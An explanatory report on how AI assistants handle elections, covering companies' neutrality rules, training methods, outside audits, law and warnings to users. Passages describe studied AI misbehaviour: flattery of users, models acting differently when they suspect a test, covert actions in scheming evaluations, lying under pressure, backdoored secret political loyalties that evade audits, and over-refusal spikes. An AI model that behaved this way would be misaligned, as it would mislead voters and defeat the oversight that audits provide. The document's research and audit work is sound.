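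Brazil's electoral court has opted for refusal in *Resolução nº 23.755* (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, 2026), which prohibits AI providers from letting their systems rank, recommend or prioritise candidates, even if the user asks. Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro's *Boca de IA* (2026) put the same election questions to seven assistants before and after the rule, and the average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% to about 78%.

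That figure counts rankings made on any basis. In one answer, Claude said it would be inappropriate to name the best candidate, then listed the contenders, starting with the leader in the polls. Candidates who polled poorly rarely appeared in any assistant's answers. An assistant could list names in random order, but it would still have to decide how much to say about each.

A blanket refusal would also have failed the Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor and asked Claude which best matched his values. A better rule would let an assistant name a match when the user has stated their priorities, provided it shows each candidate's position with a source, says how close the runner-up came, and says when it has too little information to choose. It should not infer the user's politics from stored memories, because the user may never learn which assumption produced the result.

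Some developers of voting guides have added chatbots that explain unclear questions and give background. These chatbots could also help voters work out what they think. A published formula would then produce the recommendation, so that anyone who doubted the result could check it.

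## How are assistants trained to be honest and even-handed?

Developers have to decide what they mean by honesty and neutrality before they can train an assistant to be honest and neutral. OpenAI has published its decisions in the Model Spec, and Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude. These documents describe the behaviour the companies want, and both companies acknowledge that their models sometimes fall short of it.

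### What the companies promise

In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules in a conversation. OpenAI's own instructions rank next, followed by those of businesses that build products on its models, then those of users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that most of the Spec consists of defaults that businesses and users can change. The October 2025 version covers politics in detail. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

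*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) relies more on judgement than on fixed rules, but it treats honesty almost like an absolute rule. Claude talks with so many people that a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | No lies or misleading omissions, unless an explicit instruction overrides this | Almost never, and no white lies |
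| Political opinions | Gives context on moral questions without taking a stance, but condemns genocide and slavery | Keeps its opinions on hot-button issues to itself by default |
| Contested facts | Emphasises the best-supported position, and gives views space according to their acceptance and evidence | Stays accurate, states its uncertainty, and gives several views where there is no consensus |
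| Persuasion on request | Writes for a broad audience, but won't help manipulate particular people or groups | Makes the best case for most viewpoints |
| Changes by businesses | May give the assistant a political viewpoint | May change the political defaults, but may not have Claude deceive users harmfully |

The two companies differ most on lying. In one of the Spec's examples, a business tells a bot built on GPT-4 to hide that fact. If a user asks, the approved reply is that the bot isn't sure. Claude may decline to confirm or deny which model it is, but it should never deny being Claude. The Spec tells the model to comply with businesses "without trying to police the truth", although OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some kinds of deception, so the company could act against a business that misled people.

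One of the Spec's approved replies to a question about affirmative action is "I don't have any opinions on that". This could mislead users if the model's answers consistently lean one way, and several studies have found that they do. Anthropic's approach has an advantage here, because a professional can decline to discuss politics without claiming to have no views.

The Spec's rule on persuasion depends on the audience. An assistant may write a speech for a candidate, but not a letter designed to turn 32-year-old Black men against abortion rights. If a 41-year-old father asks an assistant to change his mind about a candidate, it may give him general arguments and information on subjects he cares about, but it shouldn't tailor the persuasion to him. Otherwise, anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

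In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal data added less than half a point to persuasion, while general factual arguments worked well. The Spec therefore restricts a fairly weak technique and allows a stronger one. OpenAI also has a separate, wider ban on campaign messaging at scale, which it kept in place for the 2026 midterms. Whether a campaign will send a speech to a million people can't be determined from a single request to write it, so OpenAI has to enforce the ban by monitoring how customers use its products.

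### Rules that businesses can change

Voters may also use these models through another company's app, where the developers promise less. In one example in the Spec, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model answers no and argues against the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic says that customers who use Claude through its programming interface don't have to follow its standards of neutrality.

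Anthropic's rules conflict when a company secretly has Claude argue against rent control using only true facts. Businesses may change Claude's political defaults, but Askell and Carlsmith count selective emphasis as deception if it creates a false impression. An app that openly advertises a conservative or socialist viewpoint would not raise this problem. If the slant is hidden, Claude's constitution gives it a reason to refuse but doesn't explicitly require it to.

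Other developers have published less detailed commitments. Google says the Gemini app should present several views on political subjects in a balanced way, unless the user requests a particular one. xAI publishes system prompts for Grok, which show some of its current instructions but do not commit the company to keeping them.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted to remove political bias and have the model explain both sides of contentious issues. Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4. In Anthropic's test later that year, Llama 4 Maverick refused 9% of requests, more than any of the other five models. The companies used different prompts, so both figures may be right, but neither is a reliable estimate of how often the model refuses voters' requests.

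### From a rule to a reply

Suppose a user writes that rent control is obviously a good idea and asks whether to vote for it. A developer can influence the reply in five ways:

1. **Example answers.** The developer trains the model to imitate good replies. One might explain that rent control can protect existing tenants but discourage new building, and then ask what matters most to the voter. Claude helps to produce such material itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, it uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible replies.
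2. **Reward models.** A model trained on the preferences of people or AI systems scores possible replies.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The assistant writes many replies, the developer scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. In what Anthropic calls character training, the score depends on how closely a reply matches a written trait.
4. **System prompt.** When the user opens the app, the prompt reminds the assistant to give balanced information and use neutral terms. Anthropic says these instructions can make a substantial difference but are not foolproof.
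5. **Search.** The assistant looks up the text of the measure and recent research, or gets the voting deadline from a source that the developer has chosen.

Reinforcement learning can change an assistant's answers in different ways, depending on what the developer rewards. In the invented example below, one score predicts how much users will like each reply, and the other measures how well the reply fits the trait of fairness.

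| Draft reply | Predicted liking | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user and recommends a yes vote | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Says only that people disagree | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Explains the trade-off and asks what the voter values | 0.7 | 0.9 |

If fairness has a weight of *w* and liking has a weight of 1 − *w*, the flattering reply scores 0.8 − 0.6*w* and the informative one scores 0.7 + 0.2*w*. The informative reply scores higher only if *w* is above one-eighth. Below that, training teaches the assistant to flatter the user, even though the score includes fairness. Companies do not normally publish such weights, so readers can't tell from a list of good traits how much each one counts.

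Anthropic has published some of the traits it has used to train Claude since early 2024. One is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This would discourage a reply that recommends a yes vote. But an accurate answer about climate change may sound liberal to some readers, and if a grader penalised it for that, Claude would learn to be vague about a well-supported fact.

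Another published trait is that it is not Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. But in the constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to tell people things they might not want to hear, and calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice". A reply can satisfy both by presenting unwelcome evidence without telling the user what to conclude, but a grader has to distinguish this from pushing the user. Anthropic describes the traits as experimental and regularly revises them.

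OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of the relevant rules and reasons about them before it answers. For the rent-control question, it might work out that the effect on building is a factual matter but the choice between tenants' interests is a matter of values. The technique helps, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says it is not a complete solution.

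A grader can also reward an answer's manner more than its accuracy. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out that OpenAI's research on political bias never defines bias, although its grader checks for specific faults. An assistant could avoid all those faults and still misstate the number of homes built.

Developers can rely on outside sources instead of training for questions about voting procedures. Since October 2026, OpenAI has put information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation that works with election officials, directly into ChatGPT's answers in the United States. Live vote counts come from the Associated Press. Anthropic planned a banner that would send Claude's users to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. A shared source makes it easier to keep deadlines up to date, but an error in its data could reach users of both assistants.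 Voting information also doesn't help with policy questions, such as whether rent control works.

### Rewarding honest confidence

If a grader gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model scores best by always guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests encourage this kind of guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. But o4-mini was right slightly more often (24% compared with 22%), so a ranking based only on right answers would put it first despite its many more wrong answers.

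*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Mehul Damani and colleagues, describes a way to reward honest confidence. The model gives an answer and a probability *q* that it is right, and receives this reward:

R = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about turnout in the last mayoral election. If it states 70%, its average reward is 0.49. If it claims to be certain, the average falls to 0.40. Models trained this way stated their confidence more accurately, and their answers did not become less accurate.

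This method needs questions with known answers. It could teach an assistant to be less sure of a turnout figure, but the question of whether rent control is fair has no such answer. An assistant might also learn to give accurate probabilities on test questions and still sound too confident in ordinary prose.

### Training models to admit faults

Developers can also reward a model for reporting its own mistakes. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate report after each answer on whether it had followed its instructions. They scored the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not lower the model's reward. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke the rules without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average.

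A confession could be useful after a political answer if it disclosed that the answer had left out the evidence for one side. But confessions don't prevent slanted answers, and they can't report a slant that the model doesn't detect. If the model learned to treat one side's wording as neutral, both the answer and the confession could contain the same bias.

### Reducing flattery

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined the preferences that reward models learn from. They found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

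In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. This is a real case of the problem in the rent-control example, where a small change in weights gives the flattering reply the highest score.

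Developers can reduce flattery by training models on conversations in which the user is wrong and rewarding replies that politely disagree. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that, in its own test, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5% for GPT-4o. But in Timoneda's experiment, a later model, GPT-5.5, still adjusted its answers on abortion to the user's views.

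### Comparing statements with beliefs

An accurate answer doesn't prove that a model is honest, since the model may give a different one under pressure to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Richard Ren and colleagues, tests for this by asking a neutral question to establish what the model believes, then putting it under pressure, for example by having it act as a company's spokesperson. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the stated belief. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest under pressure.

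xAI uses this test to decide whether a model is ready for release. Its August 2025 risk framework requires a dishonesty rate below 50%. xAI reported 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. The test deliberately pushes models to lie, so these rates do not describe ordinary conversations. But a limit of one-half is loose for a company that advertises its assistant as truth-seeking.

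Other researchers look for dishonesty inside the model. As a model writes, it produces lists of numbers called activations, and a simple program called a probe can learn which patterns in them accompany deception. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested probes on Llama 3.3 in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. When they set the threshold to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies in the tests.

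The researchers still considered the probe too unreliable to serve as a robust defence. False alarms are a bigger problem when deception is rare. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about ten honest replies for every deceptive one. A probe trained on outright lies may also miss a reply that misleads people through its choice of true facts. It can't detect a sincere error, because the model's statement matches its internal state.

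### Does training for truth make a model lean left?

Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewards for truthfulness affect a model's politics in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using mostly non-political facts. They then had these models score more than 13,000 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning version. The models tended to score the left-leaning version higher, and this tendency was stronger in larger models.

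The reward models' preference for left-leaning statements was strongest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions, and weakest or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. This pattern is hard to explain by a general rule that left-leaning statements are more often true. On climate, some left-leaning statements may be more accurate. On other subjects, the reward models may have associated the wording of left-leaning statements with the wording of true ones, or kept a political lean from their original training text.

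The experiment is good evidence that training on apparently neutral facts can produce a political preference. It doesn't show that every honest assistant will lean left, because a reward model is only one part of training. Several assistants trained for both accuracy and fairness score above 90% on Anthropic's test of equal help. But comparing finished assistants can't isolate the effect of truthfulness rewards, because their developers also change many other things.

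Developers could learn more by training two copies of a model that differ only in this reward, then testing both on factual claims and, separately, on statements of value, such as that a city should put tenants' interests ahead of landlords'. A shift on factual claims might be a correction, but a shift on values would be harder to justify. Forcing every pair of statements to receive equal scores instead could remove some of the accuracy along with the bias.

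### When behaviour departs from the document

*SpecEval (2025)* used 2,360 prompts to test 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 followed the rules 79% of the time on average. It did worse on avoiding political manipulation and better on presenting varied political opinions. A company's own models judged whether its assistant had followed its rules, so a low score is hard to dismiss as an outsider's interpretation, but a high score is less reassuring because the judge may share the assistant's faults.

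OpenAI gives several reasons for such gaps. It usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may not have caught up. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and it can't cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, it might learn to be balanced when a question names both parties, then give a one-sided answer to a question about a local ballot measure that names neither.

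Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, when testers checked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for political sycophancy, it told them it thought they were testing it. Anthropic reported that the model made such remarks in about 13% of conversations in one set of automated tests. A model that suspects a test might be less likely to flatter the tester than it would be to flatter a voter.

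*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may disappear, then, when the model doesn't think it is being tested. The tests were not about politics, but the same doubt applies to political tests that look artificial.

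A system prompt can undo good training more directly, as the Grok incidents of 2025 showed. Developers can train models to resist some instructions, but OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately let businesses change an assistant's political viewpoint.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Outsiders can test promises about visible behaviour, but they have much less evidence about how a company trains its models or what it intends.

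| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude helps both sides equally | Replies to Anthropic's public test prompts | That users get similar treatment in private conversations |
| Claude's own app tells it to be even-handed | The system prompt that Anthropic publishes | That no other instructions change the effect |
| OpenAI never uses system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose | Sudden changes in ChatGPT's answers | The content and purpose of hidden messages |
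| OpenAI trains its models to benefit users, not to increase revenue | Signs of favouritism or flattery | The rewards used in training |
| Anthropic's private guidelines agree with its constitution | Replies that seem to break the constitution | The guidelines that Anthropic doesn't publish |

OpenAI has released a set of tests based on the Spec, which makes the second kind of evidence in this table somewhat easier to interpret. A public rule also lets users tell whether an assistant's behavior is a fault or a policy. If ChatGPT volunteers an opinion on abortion, for example, they can point to the sentence in the Spec that this contradicts.

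However, the companies can rewrite those sentences. OpenAI lets any employee propose changes to the Spec and requires approval from people across several departments. It publishes a record of changes, so outsiders can see when a promise is removed, but they can't vote on the changes. *Open problems with Claude’s constitution* points out that Anthropic's document does not specify who has to approve an amendment. Future management could weaken the rules on political neutrality, and the current text names nobody outside the company who could stop them.

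## What can audits, laws and warnings to users add?

A company can change its rules on political fairness, or break them without telling anyone. Outside auditors can check what its assistant does by sending it questions, varying one thing at a time, and comparing the answers.

### How an outside audit works

An audit of political answers could work like this:

1. **Fix the questions.** Auditors write several hundred prompts that voters might plausibly send, including matched pairs from opposing sides, and keep the wording the same from then on.
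2. **Repeat them.** An assistant can answer the same prompt differently each time. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, recommend 15 to 25 repeats per prompt, based on preliminary research.
3. **Keep a schedule.** The auditors send the prompts to every major assistant daily or weekly and save the answers, because nobody can find out later what an assistant would have said in October.
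4. **Vary the user.** They ask the same questions from accounts with different political histories.
5. **Read what changed.** Software can find the answers that shifted, but people have to judge whether they became less fair.

With 400 prompts, 20 repeats and five assistants, each round produces 40,000 replies. Auditors need that many to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose an assistant's refusal rate on abortion rises from 2% to 10%. If auditors send one prompt 20 times, the expected number of refusals rises from 0.4 to 2, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If they send 50 prompts 20 times each, it rises from 20 to 100.

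In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) audited 12 models on most days from July 23 to November 12, 2024, asking each one 573 questions in 22 versions. Some answers, such as predictions of the winner, should have changed during the campaign, while others, such as descriptions of a candidate's voting record before 2024, should have stayed the same. If a model without web access began to describe that record differently, its developer had probably changed something. They also included school maths problems, which could show whether an update was general or specific to elections.

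They converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists using cosine distance:

d = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The distance is 0 when two lists point in the same direction, and it grows as the answers diverge. The researchers found both gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some shifts matched announced updates, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but appeared across many questions. The audit cost about $45,000, including $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. A university could afford that, but most local newspapers could not.

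In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, a system that tracks models' refusals. It asks models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, so a refusal probably reflects the subject rather than a provocative request. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion while Texas legislators were passing a bill on the subject. The refusal rate returned to normal a week later, according to Metaxa and Engler.

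OpenAI had announced neither change, and an audit run only in July or October would have missed the one on abortion. The timing suggests a response to the news but does not prove it. Even a weekly audit could have missed Grok's "white genocide" replies, which lasted only a few hours. AI Watchman also can't detect an assistant that answers every question with a slant.

### What an audit can miss

Auditors often test models through developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps that voters use. Cen and colleagues used developer interfaces because the apps limited the number of questions and could draw on past chats. The researchers would have had to open new accounts every day to keep one day's questions from affecting the next day's answers.

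Personalised answers are harder to audit. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a method that uses three new ChatGPT accounts. The researchers gave two of them opposing political profiles through mirrored statements, such as preferring gun rights to gun control or the reverse, and let ChatGPT remember these. They used the third, which had no memory, to get answers without a profile and to test custom instructions. This method can reveal a difference between the answers two invented users get, but it can't represent the memories that millions of real users have built up over months. Voters could donate their own conversations to researchers, but donors wouldn't be typical voters, and the conversations might reveal more about them than their politics.

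Audits are also likely to miss a slant that appears only under rare conditions. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers it, an audit with 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has less than a 10% chance of triggering it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions and behave normally otherwise. Auditors who did not know the politician's name could hardly distinguish these models from unaltered ones. Knowing the name helped, but detection rates remained low.

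A chatbot's answers alone cannot establish a company's intentions. The Dutch data protection authority called the chatbots it tested before the 2025 election "clearly" but "not deliberately" biased, as International IDEA reports. The finding of bias is well supported. The chatbots hardly ever recommended D66, the party that went on to win the most votes (University of Amsterdam, 2025). But the authority would have needed evidence from inside the companies to establish whether anyone intended this.

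### Access for researchers

Metaxa and Engler want companies to make research cheaper, and legislators to protect auditors from lawsuits, because some social media companies have taken legal action to discourage research. They also criticise companies for disclosing changes to system prompts inconsistently. A dated public record of every prompt would let auditors check whether an instruction changed on the same day as the answers. But the record is useful only if it is complete, and xAI's was not. An independent inspector allowed to compare the published prompt with the live one could find omissions without seeing any user's conversations.

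Auditors would need deeper access to detect hidden loyalties. When Lamerton and Roger examined training data instead of answers, they could identify examples planted to create the loyalty, even when these made up a small fraction of the data, though precision fell as the fraction shrank. Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish all their training data, including privacy and trade secrets, but they could let a few inspectors examine it confidentially.

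### European law

Several parts of the EU's AI Act deal with political influence, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed some of the Act's dates. A separate law covers political advertising.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation by AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Regulation on political advertising | 10 October 2025 |
| Notices that users are dealing with AI, and labels on deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
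| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems sold before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including those intended to influence votes | 2 December 2027 |

The AI Act bans manipulation only when several conditions are all met, according to *Prohibited practices* from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and these must materially distort people's behaviour or be meant to. They must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *Recital 29* adds that common and lawful practices in fields such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

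An assistant with a secret instruction to list only facts against rent control might well count as deceptive. But a regulator would also have to show that the list impaired voters' ability to make an informed decision and was likely to cause significant harm. That would be hard to prove if the effect was as small as the one Velez and colleagues measured. Other laws may be easier to use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act already restrict manipulation that relies on personal data or takes place on online platforms.

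The disclosure duties are easier to enforce. The European Commission says that providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with AI, and that those who use AI to make deepfakes must label them. Those who use AI to write text on matters of public interest must also label it, unless a person has reviewed it or has editorial control. A campaign could therefore avoid labelling its articles by having someone approve each one.

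Telling users that a chatbot is AI probably does little to weaken its arguments, since AI dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking with a human. A voter would benefit more from knowing that someone had instructed the assistant to take a side.

Euronews reports that the Dutch researchers think chatbots giving voting advice might qualify as high-risk systems. The relevant category covers systems *intended* to influence elections or how people vote, so a company could argue that its general-purpose assistant falls outside it. The question will matter more when the duties for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027. Meanwhile, the EU's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to provide information, and fine them up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day they refuse. This gives it access that outside auditors lack.

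The EU regulation on political advertising requires labels that identify who paid for an advertisement and which election it concerns. It also limits targeting based on personal data and bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. In April 2024, well before the regulation applied, the Dutch authority asked parties to follow its spirit in their campaigns, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The regulation is better suited to paid deepfakes than to an assistant's slanted answers, which may have no sponsor.

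### American deepfake laws and free speech

By the end of 2025, about 28 US states had laws on political deepfakes. Most require labels, and a few ban certain deepfakes shortly before an election. California went further in 2024, with one law that let people sue over materially deceptive election content and another that required large platforms to remove or label it.

Christopher Kohls, who had used a cloned voice to parody a Kamala Harris advertisement, challenged both laws. A federal judge blocked most of the first law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. The judge also ruled that the law on platforms conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The rulings show that courts are likely to reject broad bans that also catch satire and criticism of politicians, but they don't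 rule out every state law.

States have more freedom to restrict lies about how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law against deliberately giving false polling dates would therefore be easier to defend than one against misleading claims about rent control. But most chatbot errors are unintentional. Metaxa and Engler also cite a Brennan Center review that found no enacted state law on election misinformation from chatbots.

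A law requiring assistants to be politically balanced would face a stronger objection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide that it does. Even if the output had no protection, a company could argue that how its assistant discusses politics is an editorial choice, and users could claim a right to receive the answers.

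Transparency laws also face legal limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they define categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A law requiring AI companies to explain how they define political bias might fail on similar grounds. A requirement to publish a system prompt would probably be easier to defend, because the company would be disclosing a fact about its product rather than taking a position on a disputed term.

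### The federal order on "woke AI"

The US government can impose conditions on the AI that it buys. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
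- **Ideological neutrality.** Models should be nonpartisan and should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In guidance issued on December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Vendors must provide information about their models and a way for users to report output that breaks the principles. Reuters reported that day that companies would have to measure political bias to sell to the government.

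There is a good case for parts of the order. Civil servants who use a model to summarise public comments or draft letters serve people of every party, and a hidden slant would be unfair to some of them. The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public, and it lets vendors comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results without handing over model weights. It also sensibly exempts judgements that users can readily see, so it restricts concealment rather than opinion.

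However, the only example of a dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left. A company that wants to keep its contracts has a reason to change any answer that might annoy officials, even an accurate one. That reason is stronger because the order lets agencies charge a vendor the cost of replacing a model that breaks the rules. Metaxa and Engler call the order "misguided and harmful", and warn that attempts to make models unbiased could make them somewhat less accurate.

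The courts give the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, but within limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make organisations adopt its opinions as their own in return for funding. A company could rely on this ruling if officials used a contract to change the assistant it offers the public. But the company might prefer to change the assistant quietly rather than sue, and then no court would rule on the matter.

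Companies can sell the government a separate version, so pressure from a contract need not affect the public one. Auditors could check whether it does by sending the same prompts to the public assistant before and after a company wins a contract. The government could also reduce suspicion by publishing its tests and using matched questions from both sides, so that a future administration with different politics would have little reason to rewrite them. An office that judges what is neutral runs the same risk of capture as one that judges what is true.

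### Warnings and literacy lessons

Warnings can protect users without giving an official any say over an assistant's answers. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), before talking with a persuasive chatbot, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

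Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced attitude change by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). The first experiment used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing, and the second used Grok 4.5 on 15 political questions. In the second, also telling some people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant difference, so a general warning may work even when nobody knows the chatbot's hidden aim. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, dropping by less than a point on a 100-point scale.

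Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the lesson also makes people resist accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a different kind of warning does make people resist it. Each of their 2,144 participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to correct the belief without inventing evidence.

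| What people read beforehand | Fall in agreement with the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT's training text favours the other party's views | 0.93 |
| The same, plus evidence that OpenAI's chief executive supports the other party | 0.86 |

The strongest warning weakened the correction by 28%. It also reduced the share of people who completely abandoned the misconception from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read the warning wrote and argued more, so they were resisting the chatbot rather than ignoring it. They also trusted AI less and were less willing to use it to challenge their own views.

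The researchers used only true information about the chief executive, Sam Altman. Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund, while Republicans read about his donations to Democrats. Each group could get the impression that he was on the other side. A politician could discredit an accurate assistant in the same way, by choosing which true facts to mention.

A milder warning, that AI can be biased and that people should treat it as a helpful tool rather than a definitive source, had no detectable effect on how well the correction worked. The lesson from Orchinik and Rand instead described a motive to persuade, which may explain why it worked. But the topics also differed. Their chatbots argued about contested political questions, on which people may find it easier to resist persuasion than on a factual claim. In an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories, telling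 people that the AI would try to persuade them did not clearly weaken its corrections. A lesson about motives might protect people from one-sided advocacy while doing less harm to accurate corrections, but nobody has compared the two effects directly.

A warning's effect on accurate conversations matters because most conversations with assistants are not attempts at manipulation. Suppose a warning reduced the persuasive effect of manipulative conversations by 48% and of accurate ones by 28%, and both kinds would move people equally far without the warning. Showing it before every conversation would do more good than harm only if more than about 37% of conversations were manipulative (0.28 ÷ 0.76). A warning that weakened the effect of accurate conversations less would be worth showing even if far fewer conversations were manipulative.

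Targeted warnings would do less harm than a constant message that AI is biased, which might only teach people to reject answers they dislike. An app could display a notice whenever its operator has told the model to favour a political position. Schools and election offices could teach people to ask an assistant for the best evidence on the other side and to check voting information with an official source. These habits help people use good information as well as resist bad information.

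### Choosing between assistants

If one company slants its assistant, users can switch to another, which gives the company a reason to be fair. The leading assistants do differ. The Star reports that in Forum AI's test of four chatbots, biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Someone who asks both Grok and Claude about a tax proposal therefore has a better chance of hearing each side's case than someone who asks Claude and Gemini.

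Comparing assistants is less useful for finding errors they share. Suppose three assistants each get 30% of voting questions wrong. All three would be wrong on only 2.7% of questions if their errors were independent, but on nearly 30% if they all relied on the same outdated web page. In the Forum AI test, all four chatbots routinely relied on foreign state-owned media, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

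Competition can also reward flattery, since people tend to prefer assistants that agree with them. Switching assistants becomes harder as one remembers more about its user, or when a phone or search engine offers one by default.

Companies would have more reason to compete on fairness if voters could see which assistants were fair. Few people will send the same question to four assistants 20 times each, but auditors can do it for them and publish the results before an election, with separate scores for factual accuracy and for helping each political side equally. A company that scored badly could lose users who had never noticed the slant themselves.
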